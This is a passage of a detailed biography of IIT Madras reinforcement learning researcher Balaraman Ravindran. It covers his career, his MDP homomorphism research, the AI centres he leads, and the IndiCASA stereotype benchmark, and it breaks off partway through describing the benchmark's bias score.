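# Balaraman Ravindran: reinforcement learning researcher and head of IIT Madras's AI school and centres

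## Education and academic career

Balaraman Ravindran is an Indian computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He has taught since 2004 at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public technical university in Chennai. As of mid-2026 he headed its Department of Data Science and AI. The department is part of the university's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI. According to IIT Madras' *About Me*, Ravindran has led the school from the start, as he has two research centres, the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI and the newer Centre for Responsible AI. He chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, and in 2026 the United Nations appointed him to its scientific panel on AI.

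For much of his career, Ravindran was one of few reinforcement learning specialists in India. When the journalist Sriram Sharma asked him in 2018 whether he would accept being called the country's foremost expert in the field, he agreed, "because I am the only one", then added that he was half joking.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Ravindran's standard example of reinforcement learning (RL) is learning to cycle. He used it in Sharma's profile *Wizard of AI* (2018) and in the SuperDataScience podcast episode *SDS 079* (2017). Nobody tells a child which leg to push down when the bicycle is leaning at a particular angle and moving at a particular speed. The child falls and it hurts, or stays upright and the parents clap. From this feedback, the child learns how well it did, but not what it should have done.

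That sets RL apart from supervised learning, where the program sees examples with the right answers. RL also differs from unsupervised learning. When the podcast's host, Kirill Eremenko, used the word "unsupervised", Ravindran corrected him, explaining that an unsupervised program looks for patterns in data and has no decision to make, while an RL program has to act and then gets an evaluation.

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which consist of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a handbook chapter from Ravindran's student years, he and Keerthi use the example of a robot on a grid. Each open cell is a state, and the robot can try to move north, south, east or west. If it tries to move into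 a barrier, it stays where it is. It receives a reward of −1 for every time step it spends away from the goal cell and 0 once it is there. From a cell three moves from the goal, the best possible total is −3, and any detour lowers it, so a robot that maximises its total reward takes the shortest route.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ to the power *k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the three-move route is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81, or −2.71. Keerthi and Ravindran use discounting because, without it, the sum of rewards over an endless task may not exist.

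The best attainable values, written V*, satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Anyone who knows P and R can solve the equation by dynamic programming, a family of methods older than RL. RL is used when P and R are unknown and a program has to learn by acting, or when there are too many states to work through them all.

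This is hard because rewards often come late. A game-playing program may receive a reward only at the end, when it wins, and must then work out which of its moves contributed to the win. Temporal-difference learning, one of the field's central ideas, lets the program update its estimates without waiting for the final outcome. After each step, the program adds the reward it has just received to its estimate of the next state's value, then moves its old estimate for the previous state part of the way toward that sum. Q-learning, a related method, keeps such an estimate for every pair of state and action.

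### Madurai and Bangalore

Ravindran became interested in AI through Rich and Knight's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, which he read in his first year at Thiagarajar College of Engineering in Madurai. His father, S. B. Raman, who ran a business making rubber components for car companies, had brought him the book from a trip to Singapore in the late 1980s. Ravindran studied electronics and communication engineering at the college and received his bachelor's degree in 1993.

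He told Sharma that he wanted to know how humans think, and neural networks attracted him because they had begun as an attempt to explain the brain. They disappointed him as he learned more about them, because by the early 1990s they had moved far from biology. Like most of AI, they were also out of fashion. He went on to a research master's in the Department of Computer Science and Automation at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where he found reinforcement learning.

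His adviser, S. Sathiya Keerthi, had never had a student in reinforcement learning (RL), so he took up a reading programme to be able to supervise the thesis. Ravindran has remained grateful for this. The reading led to a tutorial survey of RL, written in 1994, which covers the main algorithms of the time and the practical difficulties of using them. IIT Madras' *Complete Profile* describes the survey as one of the first of its kind. Oxford University Press then invited the two to contribute a chapter to its *Handbook of Neural Computation*. The second chapter of Ravindran's master's thesis shares much of its text with the handbook version, including the grid-world robot example.

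Ravindran's thesis, *Solution of Delayed Reinforcement Learning Problems Having Continuous Action Spaces* (1996), addresses a gap in the methods that the survey describes. Q-learning picks an action by comparing the estimated values of all the available actions. This is easy when the actions are four compass directions, but it can't be done directly when the action is a quantity such as a force, which can take any value in a range. Ravindran found fault with each of the existing remedies. Vijaykumar Gullapalli's method searched the range at random and was slow. Paul Werbos's followed the slope of the value estimate upward, which was fast but could leave the program stuck at a local maximum. Steven Bradtke's used special properties of one class of control problem and was difficult to extend to others.

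All of these were based on policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Ravindran instead proposed an extension of Q-learning, which is based on value iteration and improves the value estimates directly. He knew of no earlier method of that type for continuous actions. He tested it on the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem with an exact solution that he could compare with the learned one. He reported that the method worked well in simulation, but the test was narrow because he had designed the function approximators, the formulas that stored the learned values, specifically for this problem.

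Ravindran credits neuroscience with drawing him into RL. In both interviews he recalled reading about experiments on monkeys in which temporal-difference learning accounted for the way dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, rises and falls as the animals learn. He told Sharma that the author was the neuroscientist Read Montague. The obvious candidate is *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (1996), in which Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed that dopamine activity above or below its baseline signals an error in the brain's prediction of reward, much like the correction in temporal-difference learning. But that paper appeared on 1 March 1996, and by his own account Ravindran had been working on RL since 1994. The survey was long finished by then, and his thesis is dated the following month.

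He may have met the idea in an earlier form. In *The Predictive Brain*, Montague and Sejnowski (1994) had already suggested, drawing on work from 1992 and 1993, that dopamine and similar systems, which reach large areas of the brain from a few small clusters of cells, could report errors in predicted reward. But neither the master's thesis nor the handbook chapter cites Montague, so Ravindran may instead be remembering the 1996 paper as a couple of years older than it is. He told Sharma that the link with neuroscience got him into RL and that the link with psychology has kept him there.

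### Barto's laboratory at Amherst

Ravindran wanted to do his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where the field had started. Sharma credits the survey with getting him in. His application nearly failed because the courier delivered it to another school. Ravindran later wrote that it reached Amherst through the efforts of Sharon Mallory, the department's graduate program manager, and Rosalyn Black at MIT.

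His adviser was Andrew Barto. Barto and his former student Richard Sutton laid the foundations of RL from the early 1980s on and wrote its standard textbook. They received the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for this work (ACM, 2025).

In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Ravindran recalls that in the early stages he left meetings with his supervisor, Barto, with a different book each week, on potential fields, category theory or statistics, because Barto had seen a connection to the problem. He said on the podcast that Barto gave students room to explore and never forced his own ideas on them. Ravindran settled on the question of when one decision problem can stand in for another, and his work on it draws on fields well outside RL, chiefly algebra and automata theory.

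Rod Grupen, a roboticist on the thesis committee, also helped Ravindran with symmetry groups, and Neil Berthier discussed developmental psychology with him. Sutton was at Amherst too during Ravindran's first two years. Ravindran's laboratory changed its name from Adaptive Networks to Autonomous Learning while he was a member. His colleagues there attended his practice talks, and he thanked a few by name for attending more than their share.

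He received his doctorate in February 2004, nearly eight years after his master's thesis. He told SuperDataScience, "I actually took my time finishing my PhD."

### IIT Madras

Ravindran says he had known since the age of five that he wanted to teach. His mother was a professor of economics, and her father, S. Banumoorthy, to whom Ravindran dedicated his doctoral thesis, was a professor of English. Ravindran applied to the Indian Institutes of Technology in Bombay and Madras, received offers from both, and chose Madras, at a basic pay of 12,000 rupees. He has been there ever since, apart from visiting posts.

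| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 – March 2009 | Assistant professor | IIT Madras |
| March 2009 – March 2018 | Associate professor | IIT Madras |
| June – December 2012 | Visiting faculty | Indian Institute of Science, Bangalore |
| 1 – 15 May 2014 | Visiting fellow | University of Technology Sydney (inferred) |
| From 2018 | Professor | IIT Madras |
| August 2019 – September 2024 | Mindtree Faculty Fellow | IIT Madras |
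| August 2020 – July 2021 | Visiting researcher | Google Research (inferred) |
| August 2021 – March 2024 | Affiliate professor | TCS Research |
| From January 2026 | Professor, higher administrative grade | IIT Madras |

IIT Madras gives no starting date for the full professorship, so the 2018 date is inferred from the end of his associate professorship in March of that year. The higher administrative grade is a senior pay grade for professors and does not change the title. IIT Madras names the three hosts of his visiting posts without dates, and its dated list omits the hosts. An older version of IIT Madras' *About Me* places the 2012 visit in the Department of Computer Science and Automation, the Bangalore department where he had been a student. The two-week visit in 2014 was to a computer science department, so it was probably at Sydney, and his year as a visiting researcher was therefore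 probably at Google.

Ravindran's Mindtree fellowship, named after an Indian software company, ended in September 2024. A profile on IIT Madras's website still lists it as current, as does *GC REAIM Commissioner*, from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague.

Other companies have funded his research through gifts and grants. Yahoo did so in 2009 and 2014, the chip-equipment maker KLA Tencor four times between 2014 and 2019, and Google twice in 2021. Intel, Amazon, Adobe and the data firm Verisk each contributed once.

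Ravindran was secretary of the Indian chapter of SIGKDD, the ACM's data mining group, from 2012 to 2015, then vice-president, and then president from 2018 to 2021.

### Teaching and supervision

Many people outside IIT Madras know Ravindran from the video lectures he recorded for the National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning (NPTEL), an Indian government scheme that puts university courses online for free. By 2017 he had taught three NPTEL courses, on data science, machine learning and RL. Students could do weekly graded exercises, ask questions in a live chat room and pay to take a supervised exam.

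He recorded his lectures partly because India has too few highly qualified teachers for its many colleges. He also recorded the RL lectures because, at the time, he could find hardly any good ones online, from India or anywhere else.

The RL videos show a real class, and viewers can hear the students answering. Ravindran had to move around less so that the camera could follow him. He had recorded the data science course without an audience and disliked the result, because he found that he taught differently with nobody in front of him. Eremenko, who had learned several RL methods from the videos, told Ravindran that while watching at home he had once answered a question before anyone in the class did.

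His on-campus machine learning course was drawing more than 100 students a year by 2017. He also designed the university's interdisciplinary dual degree in data science and ran it for its first three years.

By mid-2026, Ravindran had supervised 12 doctoral and 46 research master's students who completed their degrees, and ten more doctoral and four more master's students were in progress. He had also supervised the projects of 49 M.Tech, 87 dual-degree and 53 B.Tech students. In 2017 he put the number of graduate students from his group at about 27. If he was counting only research degrees, more than half of the 58 research graduates have finished since then, while he was also building up the centres and the school.

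Abhishek Naik, one of Ravindran's dual-degree students, told Sharma in 2018 that people left meetings with Ravindran with many new directions to explore. Naik attributed this as much to Ravindran's feel for the psychology behind RL as to his technical knowledge. By then, former students had gone to Microsoft, Google, IBM and Amazon, and one was in Montreal working under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

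### Honours

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, elected Ravindran a Fellow for contributions to the foundations and applications of reinforcement learning. AAAI had made him a Senior Member in 2020 for longstanding contributions to AI. The ACM named him a Distinguished Member in 2021 for scientific contributions to computing. The Indian National Academy of Engineering elected him a Fellow in 2023, with a citation covering engineering and technology in general.

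Several more recent awards come from less well-known bodies. The Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association made him a Fellow in 2025, and the National Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave him its Artificial Intelligence Exploration Award in 2026 for theoretical advances in RL and sequential decision-making. Forbes India and the investment firm Accel put him on a 2025 list of 30 Indians leading work in AI, a journalistic selection that carries less scientific weight than election by a learned society. Thiagarajar College of Engineering, where he had started out in electronics, named him a distinguished alumnus, also in 2025.

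## Research: when two decision problems are the same

Ravindran's work on the foundations of reinforcement learning goes back to his doctoral thesis, in which he set out when a small decision problem can stand in for a large one. Large problems are slow to learn because the program has to try many actions in many states. Some of that effort is wasted because many situations differ only in ways that don't affect the task.

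The goal determines which differences matter. Ravindran gives the example of blocks that each have a colour, a position and a label. A robot fetching a green block can ignore the labels, while a robot fetching block B can ignore the colours. He wanted a general test for when a program can discard information and still find the best policy.

### The symmetric grid

His main example is another robot on a grid, this time a square grid that is symmetric about the diagonal from south-west to north-east, with the goal on that diagonal. Cells A and B are mirror images of each other across the diagonal. Going east from A and going north from B both bring the robot one step closer to the goal, and the two cells it reaches are again mirror images. The best action at A therefore gives the best action at B, after swapping east with north and west with south. The robot can fold the grid along the diagonal,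 solve the smaller problem, and mirror the solution onto the other half.

Thomas Dean and Robert Givan had published a method for shrinking MDPs in 1997. They merged two states only if the same action had the same effect in both. East from A matches north from B rather than east from B, so their rule keeps the two cells separate. Ravindran and Barto point out in *SMDP Homomorphisms* that the grid does not shrink at all without action maps that differ by state. Ravindran's main innovation was to allow such maps.

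Martin Zinkevich and Tucker Balch partly anticipated Ravindran's work in 2001, when they defined symmetries of MDPs by comparing pairs of states and actions, as he did. But according to Ravindran, they did not connect their definition to group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) or to any method for building a smaller problem.

### MDP homomorphisms

An MDP homomorphism maps one MDP onto another, usually smaller, while preserving transition probabilities and rewards. Ravindran adapted the idea from the theory of finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read input. Mathematicians had used homomorphisms since the 1960s to find smaller automata with the same behaviour. To apply the idea to MDPs, he had to account for chance, rewards and a choice of actions.

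The map has two parts. A state map f takes each state s of the original problem to a state f(s) of the small one. Then, for each state s, an action map g_s translates the actions available at s into actions available at f(s). In the grid, f takes A and B to the same cell, g_A leaves east as east, and g_B turns north into east. The map is a homomorphism if two conditions hold for all states s and s′ and every action a available at s:

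P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), summed over every state s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P′ and R′ are the transition probabilities and rewards of the small problem. Under the first condition, the chance of reaching a merged state in the small problem equals the total chance of reaching any of its members in the original. Under the second, the rewards in the two problems are equal.

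Ravindran proved that the best attainable values are then equal too, so Q*(s, a) = Q*(f(s), g_s(a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. He used induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the value of an action is its reward, and the rewards are equal by the second condition. Suppose the values agree when m steps are left. Then all the members of a merged state have the same value. By the first condition, the chance of reaching one of them is the same in both problems, so the values also agree when m + 1 steps are left. As the number of steps grows, these values approach Q*.

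The program still needs a policy for the original problem, even when the two problems have equal values. Ravindran obtains one by "lifting" the small problem's policy. In state s, the program looks up the action that the small policy prescribes at f(s) and uses g_s to translate that action back into one available in s. If several actions in s correspond to the same small action, the program divides that action's probability equally among them. Ravindran proved that an optimal policy for the small problem always lifts to an optimal policy for the original.

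Ravindran's conditions involve only transitions and rewards, so a designer who knows those, or knows that a problem is symmetric, can shrink it before solving it. Merging all state-action pairs with the same optimal value, whatever their transitions, would shrink many problems further, but the optimal values are usually unknown until the problem is solved.

### A worked example

Ravindran illustrates the method with an abstract MDP of four states and two actions, giving eight state-action pairs. The program receives a reward of 1 when it reaches s4, and then stays there. The table lists expected rewards, so an action that reaches s4 with probability 0.8 has a reward of 0.8. The small problem has three states, σ1, σ2 and σ3, and the last column shows what each pair maps to in it.

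| State and action | Next state (probability) | Expected reward | Pair in the small problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a1 | s2 (0.8), s3 (0.2) | 0 | σ1, α1 |
| s1, a2 | s2 (0.2), s3 (0.8) | 0 | σ1, α1 |
| s2, a1 | s4 (0.8), s1 (0.2) | 0.8 | σ2, α2 |
| s2, a2 | s4 (0.2), s1 (0.8) | 0.2 | σ2, α1 |
| s3, a1 | s4 (0.2), s1 (0.8) | 0.2 | σ2, α1 |
| s3, a2 | s4 (0.8), s1 (0.2) | 0.8 | σ2, α2 |
| s4, a1 | s4 (1) | 0 | σ3, α1 |
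| s4, a2 | s4 (1) | 0 | σ3, α1 |

The states s2 and s3 are the same except that their actions have swapped roles. Dean and Givan's method cannot merge them, because a1 usually succeeds in one and usually fails in the other. Ravindran's method can merge them, which leaves three states and four state-action pairs.

A program can find this reduction with a simple procedure that Ravindran adapted from Dean and Givan. It first groups pairs with equal rewards, which here gives three groups, with rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups of states. The zero-reward group contains the pairs for s1, which always lead to s2 or s3, and the pairs for s4, which lead only back to s4, so the procedure splits it in two. No further splits are needed. The running time is linear in the number of pairs and quadratic in the number of final groups.

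The small problem is easy to solve by hand. With a discount factor of 0.9, σ1 is worth 0.9 times σ2, because its only action leads there without a reward. If the program takes α2 in σ2, it expects a reward of 0.8 and has a 0.2 chance of going back to σ1. This gives

V*(σ2) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V*(σ1) = 0.8 + 0.162 × V*(σ2)

so σ2 is worth about 0.955 and σ1 about 0.859. Taking α1 in σ2 would be worth only about 0.819. Lifted back, the policy takes a1 in s2 and a2 in s3. In s1 and s4 it picks either action with probability one half, since the choice makes no difference there.

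### When the match is not exact

Ravindran accepts that real problems rarely match exactly, and calls his own conditions very strong. In the grid, for example, moving east might succeed 90% of the time and moving north only 80%. A and B would then no longer be equivalent, although treating them as equivalent might do little harm.

In Ravindran's approximate homomorphism, the small problem uses the average transition probabilities and rewards of the state-action pairs it merges. Ravindran and Barto's later paper *Approximate Homomorphisms* allows a weighted average, with more weight on the pairs the program encounters more often. A program that learns from experience applies this weighting automatically, because common pairs make up more of its experience.

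By this definition any MDP is an approximate image of any other, so the definition is useful only with a measure of how much the approximation costs. Ravindran derived one from results that Ward Whitt had published in 1978. Take the best policy for the small problem and lift it to the original. In any state, the value it loses compared with the truly optimal policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ K_r + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × K_p/2 ]

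Here K_r is the largest error in the rewards and δ is the range of rewards in the small problem. K_p is the largest error in the transition probabilities, summed over all the merged states an action might lead to. If one percentage point of probability goes to the wrong merged state, K_p is 0.02, because one state has 0.01 too much and another has 0.01 too little.

With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 0.8, and no error in the rewards, a K_p of 0.02 gives a bound of 1.44. That is somewhat informative, since the largest possible return is 8, from receiving 0.8 at every step forever. A K_p of 0.2 gives a bound of 14.4, which is uninformative because no policy could lose that much.

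The bound also weakens quickly as the program looks further ahead. At a discount factor of 0.99, even the smaller error of 0.02 gives a bound of 158.4, more than the largest possible return of 80. Even a bound of 1.44 guarantees nothing in a problem like the four-state example, where the program can collect its reward only once and no state is worth more than 1.

The real loss may be far below the bound. A program acts optimally as long as it ranks the best action first in each state, which it can do even when its values are quite wrong. Ravindran and Barto note that the loss can be zero even when the match is inexact. The theorem is therefore most useful for near-perfect matches, and for rougher ones a designer has to find the loss by experiment.

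### One skill for five rooms

Ravindran's own experiments use a building with five rooms off a central corridor. Each room is a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and an object to collect, and moves fail 10% of the time. The program gets a reward only when it has all five objects. The building as a whole can't usefully be reduced to a smaller equivalent problem, but the rooms are rotated or reflected copies of one another.

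To exploit this, Ravindran built on options, which Sutton and colleagues had introduced in 1999. An option is a skill with many steps, such as fetching the object and leaving the room, that the program can select as a single action. The program learns Ravindran's relativized option once, in an abstract room, and translates it to each real room through a homomorphism that holds only inside the rooms. If the abstract policy selects east, the program goes east in rooms 1 and 2, west in rooms 3 and 4, and north in room 5.

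He compared a program that used one relativized option with another that learned a separate option for each room, averaging the results over 100 runs. The program with the shared option improved by 60% on its initial performance within 40 trials, while the one with separate options needed 110. The two eventually performed equally well. A third program, with no options, took around 30,000 trials to learn a reasonable policy. Most of the gain over that program came from using options, and Ravindran acknowledged that sharing them added much less. He expected sharing to matter more in problems with more repetition.

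He then varied only how often moves failed, from never in one room to half the time in another. The shared option still learned faster than separate options and performed as well in the end, because the same policy was best in every room. When he gave the rooms differently shaped obstacles, the shared option learned faster at first but ended slightly worse, by a statistically significant margin. In some other inexact cases, the program with the shared option sometimes failed to complete the task even after considerable training.

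Ravindran had a way to anticipate such failures. He marked every cell that was blocked in some rooms and clear in others, rather than averaging the rooms, and solved the abstract room twice, once with all the marked cells clear and once with all of them blocked. With the cells clear, the task takes 24 steps from the doorway and has a value of 0.9 to the power 24, or about 0.080. With them blocked, the value is 0.9 to the power 28, or about 0.052. These figures are close, so sharing the skill looks reasonable. If the marked cells could together cut the object off from the door, the lower value would be zero, and the designer would know that the shared skill might fail.

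A more serious limitation is how much the designer has to know in advance. In these experiments Ravindran specified how to break the task into rooms and how each room maps onto the abstract one. Later in the thesis he relaxed the second requirement by giving the program a list of possible reflections and rotations and letting it learn from experience which one suited each room. He still had to divide the task into rooms himself, and he doubted that anyone would soon build a program that could break down any task on its own.

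### How hard it is to find symmetries

At IIT Madras, Ravindran and his student Shravan Narayanamurthy studied whether a program could find the symmetries itself. A symmetry of an MDP is a way of relabelling its states and actions that leaves the transitions and rewards unchanged, such as reflecting the grid across its diagonal.

Every group of symmetries yields a homomorphism, but some homomorphisms involve no symmetry. Ravindran gives the example of a state that leads to one of three others, each of which leads straight to the goal. If the three are equally likely, they are interchangeable and the problem is symmetric. Unequal probabilities remove the symmetry, but the program can still merge the three states.

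In *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) looked for a fast way to find symmetries, along the lines of the splitting procedure, but the approach did not carry over. They say they had expected symmetries to be easier to find than homomorphisms in general, since symmetries are a special case. But to check a symmetry, a program needs to know exactly which state corresponds to which, rather than only the total probability of reaching each group of states, which is enough to check a homomorphism.

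They proved instead that finding the symmetries of an MDP is "Isomorphism Complete", meaning that it is as hard, up to a polynomial factor in running time, as deciding whether two graphs (networks of points and connecting lines) are identical apart from their labels. It is at least as hard because any graph can be treated as a very simple MDP. To show that it is no harder, they turned the MDP into a graph with states as points and transitions as lines. Each line carries the probabilities and rewards of all the actions that connect its two states, sorted by size so that the names of the actions don't matter. A standard graph program can then find the symmetries of the states, and a further step recovers the matching of the actions.

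Graph isomorphism is unusual in the theory of computation because, as of March 2026, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for it or proved it NP-complete, which would put it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, in the revised *Graph Isomorphism* (2025)). László Babai announced an algorithm in 2015 that came close to polynomial time. He withdrew his claim about its speed in January 2017, then announced five days later that he had fixed the error, according to an update to Quanta Magazine's original report (2015). Graph programs usually run much faster than their worst case, so the 2008 result was encouraging for practical use.

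Narayanamurthy and Ravindran tested the method with a graph program called NAutY. On square grids with fourfold symmetry, finding the symmetries took almost half the time saved by solving the smaller problem. They reported that they could still solve grids twice as large in the same time.

The authors thought a simplified football game was symmetric about its centre line, but the method showed that it wasn't, because after a collision the players always returned to the same starting position. Once they had corrected this, the method found symmetries they had overlooked. A player next to a wall, for example, can either stand still or walk into the wall, with the same result. But on a pitch of 11 by 10 squares, the two players can occupy 11,990 different combinations of positions, and by that size the authors had reached the largest graph that NAutY could handle.

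Even a ready-made reduction has limited benefits. In his master's thesis under Ravindran, *Abstraction Using Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, Narayanamurthy (2007) calculated that the speedup from solving the smaller problem is at most the square of the reduction in states. In practice, the speedup is closer to the reduction itself, because each state leads to only a few others. In his tests on grids, a fourfold reduction made the standard solution method 3.1 to 3.8 times as fast. He also tried using the symmetries without building a smaller problem. This slowed the standard method, which sweeps through every state, but helped another that concentrates on the states the program visits.

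### Deep reinforcement learning and action repetition

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to store policies and values, have since used MDP homomorphisms. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, Elise van der Pol and colleagues (2020) built known symmetries into the network. If the picture of the game is reflected, the network's outputs for the actions change to match, so it does not have to learn both cases. Their networks learned faster than ordinary ones at balancing a pole on a cart, moving around a grid and playing the video game Pong. The designer still has to supply the symmetry, as Ravindran did with his rooms.

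Sahand Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2022) removed some of that burden in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*. They extended the definition to continuous states and actions, and their program learns the map and the policy together. One of the colleagues, Doina Precup, had been in Barto's laboratory with Ravindran.

Ravindran has also continued to work on skills that last more than one step. Most RL programs choose a new action at every step, even when it would be best to repeat the last one. In *Learning to Repeat* (2017), Sahil Sharma, Aravind Srinivas and Ravindran had the program choose both an action and the number of steps for which to repeat it. They called the method FiGAR, short for fine-grained action repetition. Adding it to three existing algorithms improved results, with one algorithm tested in each of three domains: Atari games, simulated robot movement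 and car racing. However, the program cannot react to anything unexpected until it has finished repeating the action.

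## The AI centres and school at IIT Madras

Ravindran has built up much of the AI organisation at IIT Madras. He became head of the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI (RBCDSAI) in August 2017, the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) in April 2023 and the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI (WSAI) in January 2024. The school now contains both centres, several other centres and labs, and one teaching department, Data Science and AI (DSAI). In September 2026 he still headed the school, the department and both centres, according to *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026).

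### The Robert Bosch Centre

RBCDSAI grew out of the Interdisciplinary Laboratory for Data Science, which IIT Madras had funded to encourage its departments to work together. On 4 August 2017 the university signed an agreement with the Indian software subsidiary of Bosch, the German engineering company. The subsidiary promised 3 to 4 crore rupees (30 to 40 million rupees, or roughly half a million dollars) a year for five years, according to Bosch's *Taking the next big leap through basic and applied research* (2017). By the formal inauguration in February 2019, the plan was for 2.5 million euros over five years, or slightly more than 20 crore rupees (The News Minute's *Bosch to invest Rs 20 crore in Artificial Intelligence centre*).

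The agreement named five research themes: deep learning, reinforcement learning, network analytics, interpretable machine learning and "domain aware" AI. Reinforcement learning and network analytics were Ravindran's own fields. The centre's basic research has included reinforcement learning that keeps a system safe and stable, and methods for learning from limited or partial data. Its applied work covers manufacturing, finance, smart cities, and biology and health care.

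Bosch wanted closer links between the university and industry, and Ravindran already had such links. RBCDSAI's profile *Balaraman Ravindran*, from when he was president of the Indian SIGKDD chapter, lists Ericsson, General Motors, IBM and Applied Materials among the companies whose research labs he had worked with on data mining and machine learning.

The centre also planned a portal of curated Indian datasets, with open tools for using them, because many AI methods need large amounts of data to work well in Indian conditions. Ravindran has remained concerned about the shortage of Indian data, and several later projects at the school are meant to reduce it.

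RBCDSAI has published more than 220 papers, according to WSAI's *Our Research Centres*, and its researchers come from over 14 departments. It also brought in visitors and news of what industry wanted, according to *The AI Engine* (2025), an article in IIT Madras's own magazine, Shaastra. Demand for teaching grew quickly in the same years. The university's dual degree in data science began in 2018 with 25 students and admitted 75 in its fourth year.

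### The Centre for Responsible AI

RBCDSAI launched CeRAI in 2023 to work on responsible AI, which means making AI systems fair, explainable, safe and accountable in use. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state for electronics and information technology, inaugurated it on 27 April, and it held its first workshop on 15 May, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. Newspapers often date the centre to the workshop, when many of them first covered it.

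CeRAI is a "virtual" centre, which seems to mean that most of its researchers come from elsewhere in the university. Two of its core members in 2023, Arun Rajkumar and Harish Guruprasad, are now on the school's core faculty. The centre also has its own staff, including a policy analyst.

Companies support CeRAI by joining a consortium with at least two membership levels, platinum and gold. Google became the first platinum member with a grant of $1 million (The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023)). Ericsson (2023) joined at the same level for five years, and Roche Diagnostics became a gold member in February 2025 (BioSpectrum's *IIT Madras’ Centre for Responsible AI teams up with Roche Diagnostics* (2025)). Neither later announcement gives a sum.

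Members help pay for the research and take part in it. Ericsson's agreement covers all of CeRAI's research activities. The company expects AI to run future mobile networks, and one of the projects shown when it joined used reinforcement learning to resolve conflicts between goals for the same network. Roche's agreement covers AI for diagnostic tests. In May 2026 WSAI reserved the morning of its annual research showcase for consortium members and invited guests, and opened the afternoon to a wider audience.

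CeRAI also aims to become India's standard body for recommending AI guidelines and policies. It therefore advises on AI rules while taking money from companies that build or use AI.

As part of its policy work, CeRAI launched eight reports and initiatives at a conclave in October 2025. One, by Omir Kumar and Krishnan Narayanan, examines how algorithms and human managers together direct delivery riders and drivers (CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*). In December, CeRAI held a two-day meeting on an "AI Safety Commons", a shared, open collection of safety resources (IIT Madras (2025)). It was a knowledge partner for the government's India AI Impact Summit in 2026, according to DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI’s role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit*.

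In November 2026 CeRAI and the school published a white paper, *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. It argues that India relies too much on large, expensive models and should build smaller, specialised systems that work in many languages. The aim is to get the most public value from the least computing power, energy and money (Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026)).

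### IndiCASA: measuring Indian stereotypes

One of CeRAI's technical projects tests whether language models repeat Indian stereotypes. Most of these tests come from the West and focus on gender and race. *IndiCASA* (Santhosh, Akshay Govind and colleagues, 2025) covers caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. Ravindran is the fourth of the paper's five authors.

Caste shows why the task is hard. A sentence about a Brahmin family in a mansion fits the stereotype that Brahmins are well off, while the same sentence about a Dalit family contradicts the stereotype that Dalits are poor. Standard software for comparing texts treats the two sentences as nearly identical because they differ by a single word. Context also matters, because Brahmins and Kshatriyas both fit the mansion stereotype, but people associate vegetarian food more with Brahmins.

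The researchers started from IndiBias, an existing set of 800 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair typically differ by one word, so a program trained only on these might learn to recognise the names of groups without learning the stereotypes. The researchers therefore had three language models write new versions. For each original sentence, the models wrote ten stereotypes and ten "anti-stereotypes", which reverse the usual association, giving 40 new sentences per pair.

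Language experts then removed duplicates and corrected errors. Social scientists discarded sentences with no clear stereotype or anti-stereotype and checked the rest for cultural accuracy. This left 2,575 sentences, of which 1,390 were stereotypes and 1,185 anti-stereotypes. Gender had the most sentences (853) and disability the fewest (298).

The team used these sentences to train an encoder, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two sentences are. Training moved stereotypes closer to each other and further from anti-stereotypes. To check the result, the researchers compared sentences about the same subject, taking the average similarity between sentences of the same kind and subtracting the average between sentences of opposite kinds. On sentences held back from training, this gap rose from 0.016 to 0.445 for the encoder they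 chose.

They then tested seven language models on IndiBias sentences with a word blanked out. A model might have to say which family lived in a luxurious mansion, for example. The encoder compared each completed sentence with a known stereotype and a known anti-stereotype, and counted it as whichever was closer. If p is the share of stereotypes, the bias score is

100 × ( |0.5 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| ) = 200 × |p − 0.5|

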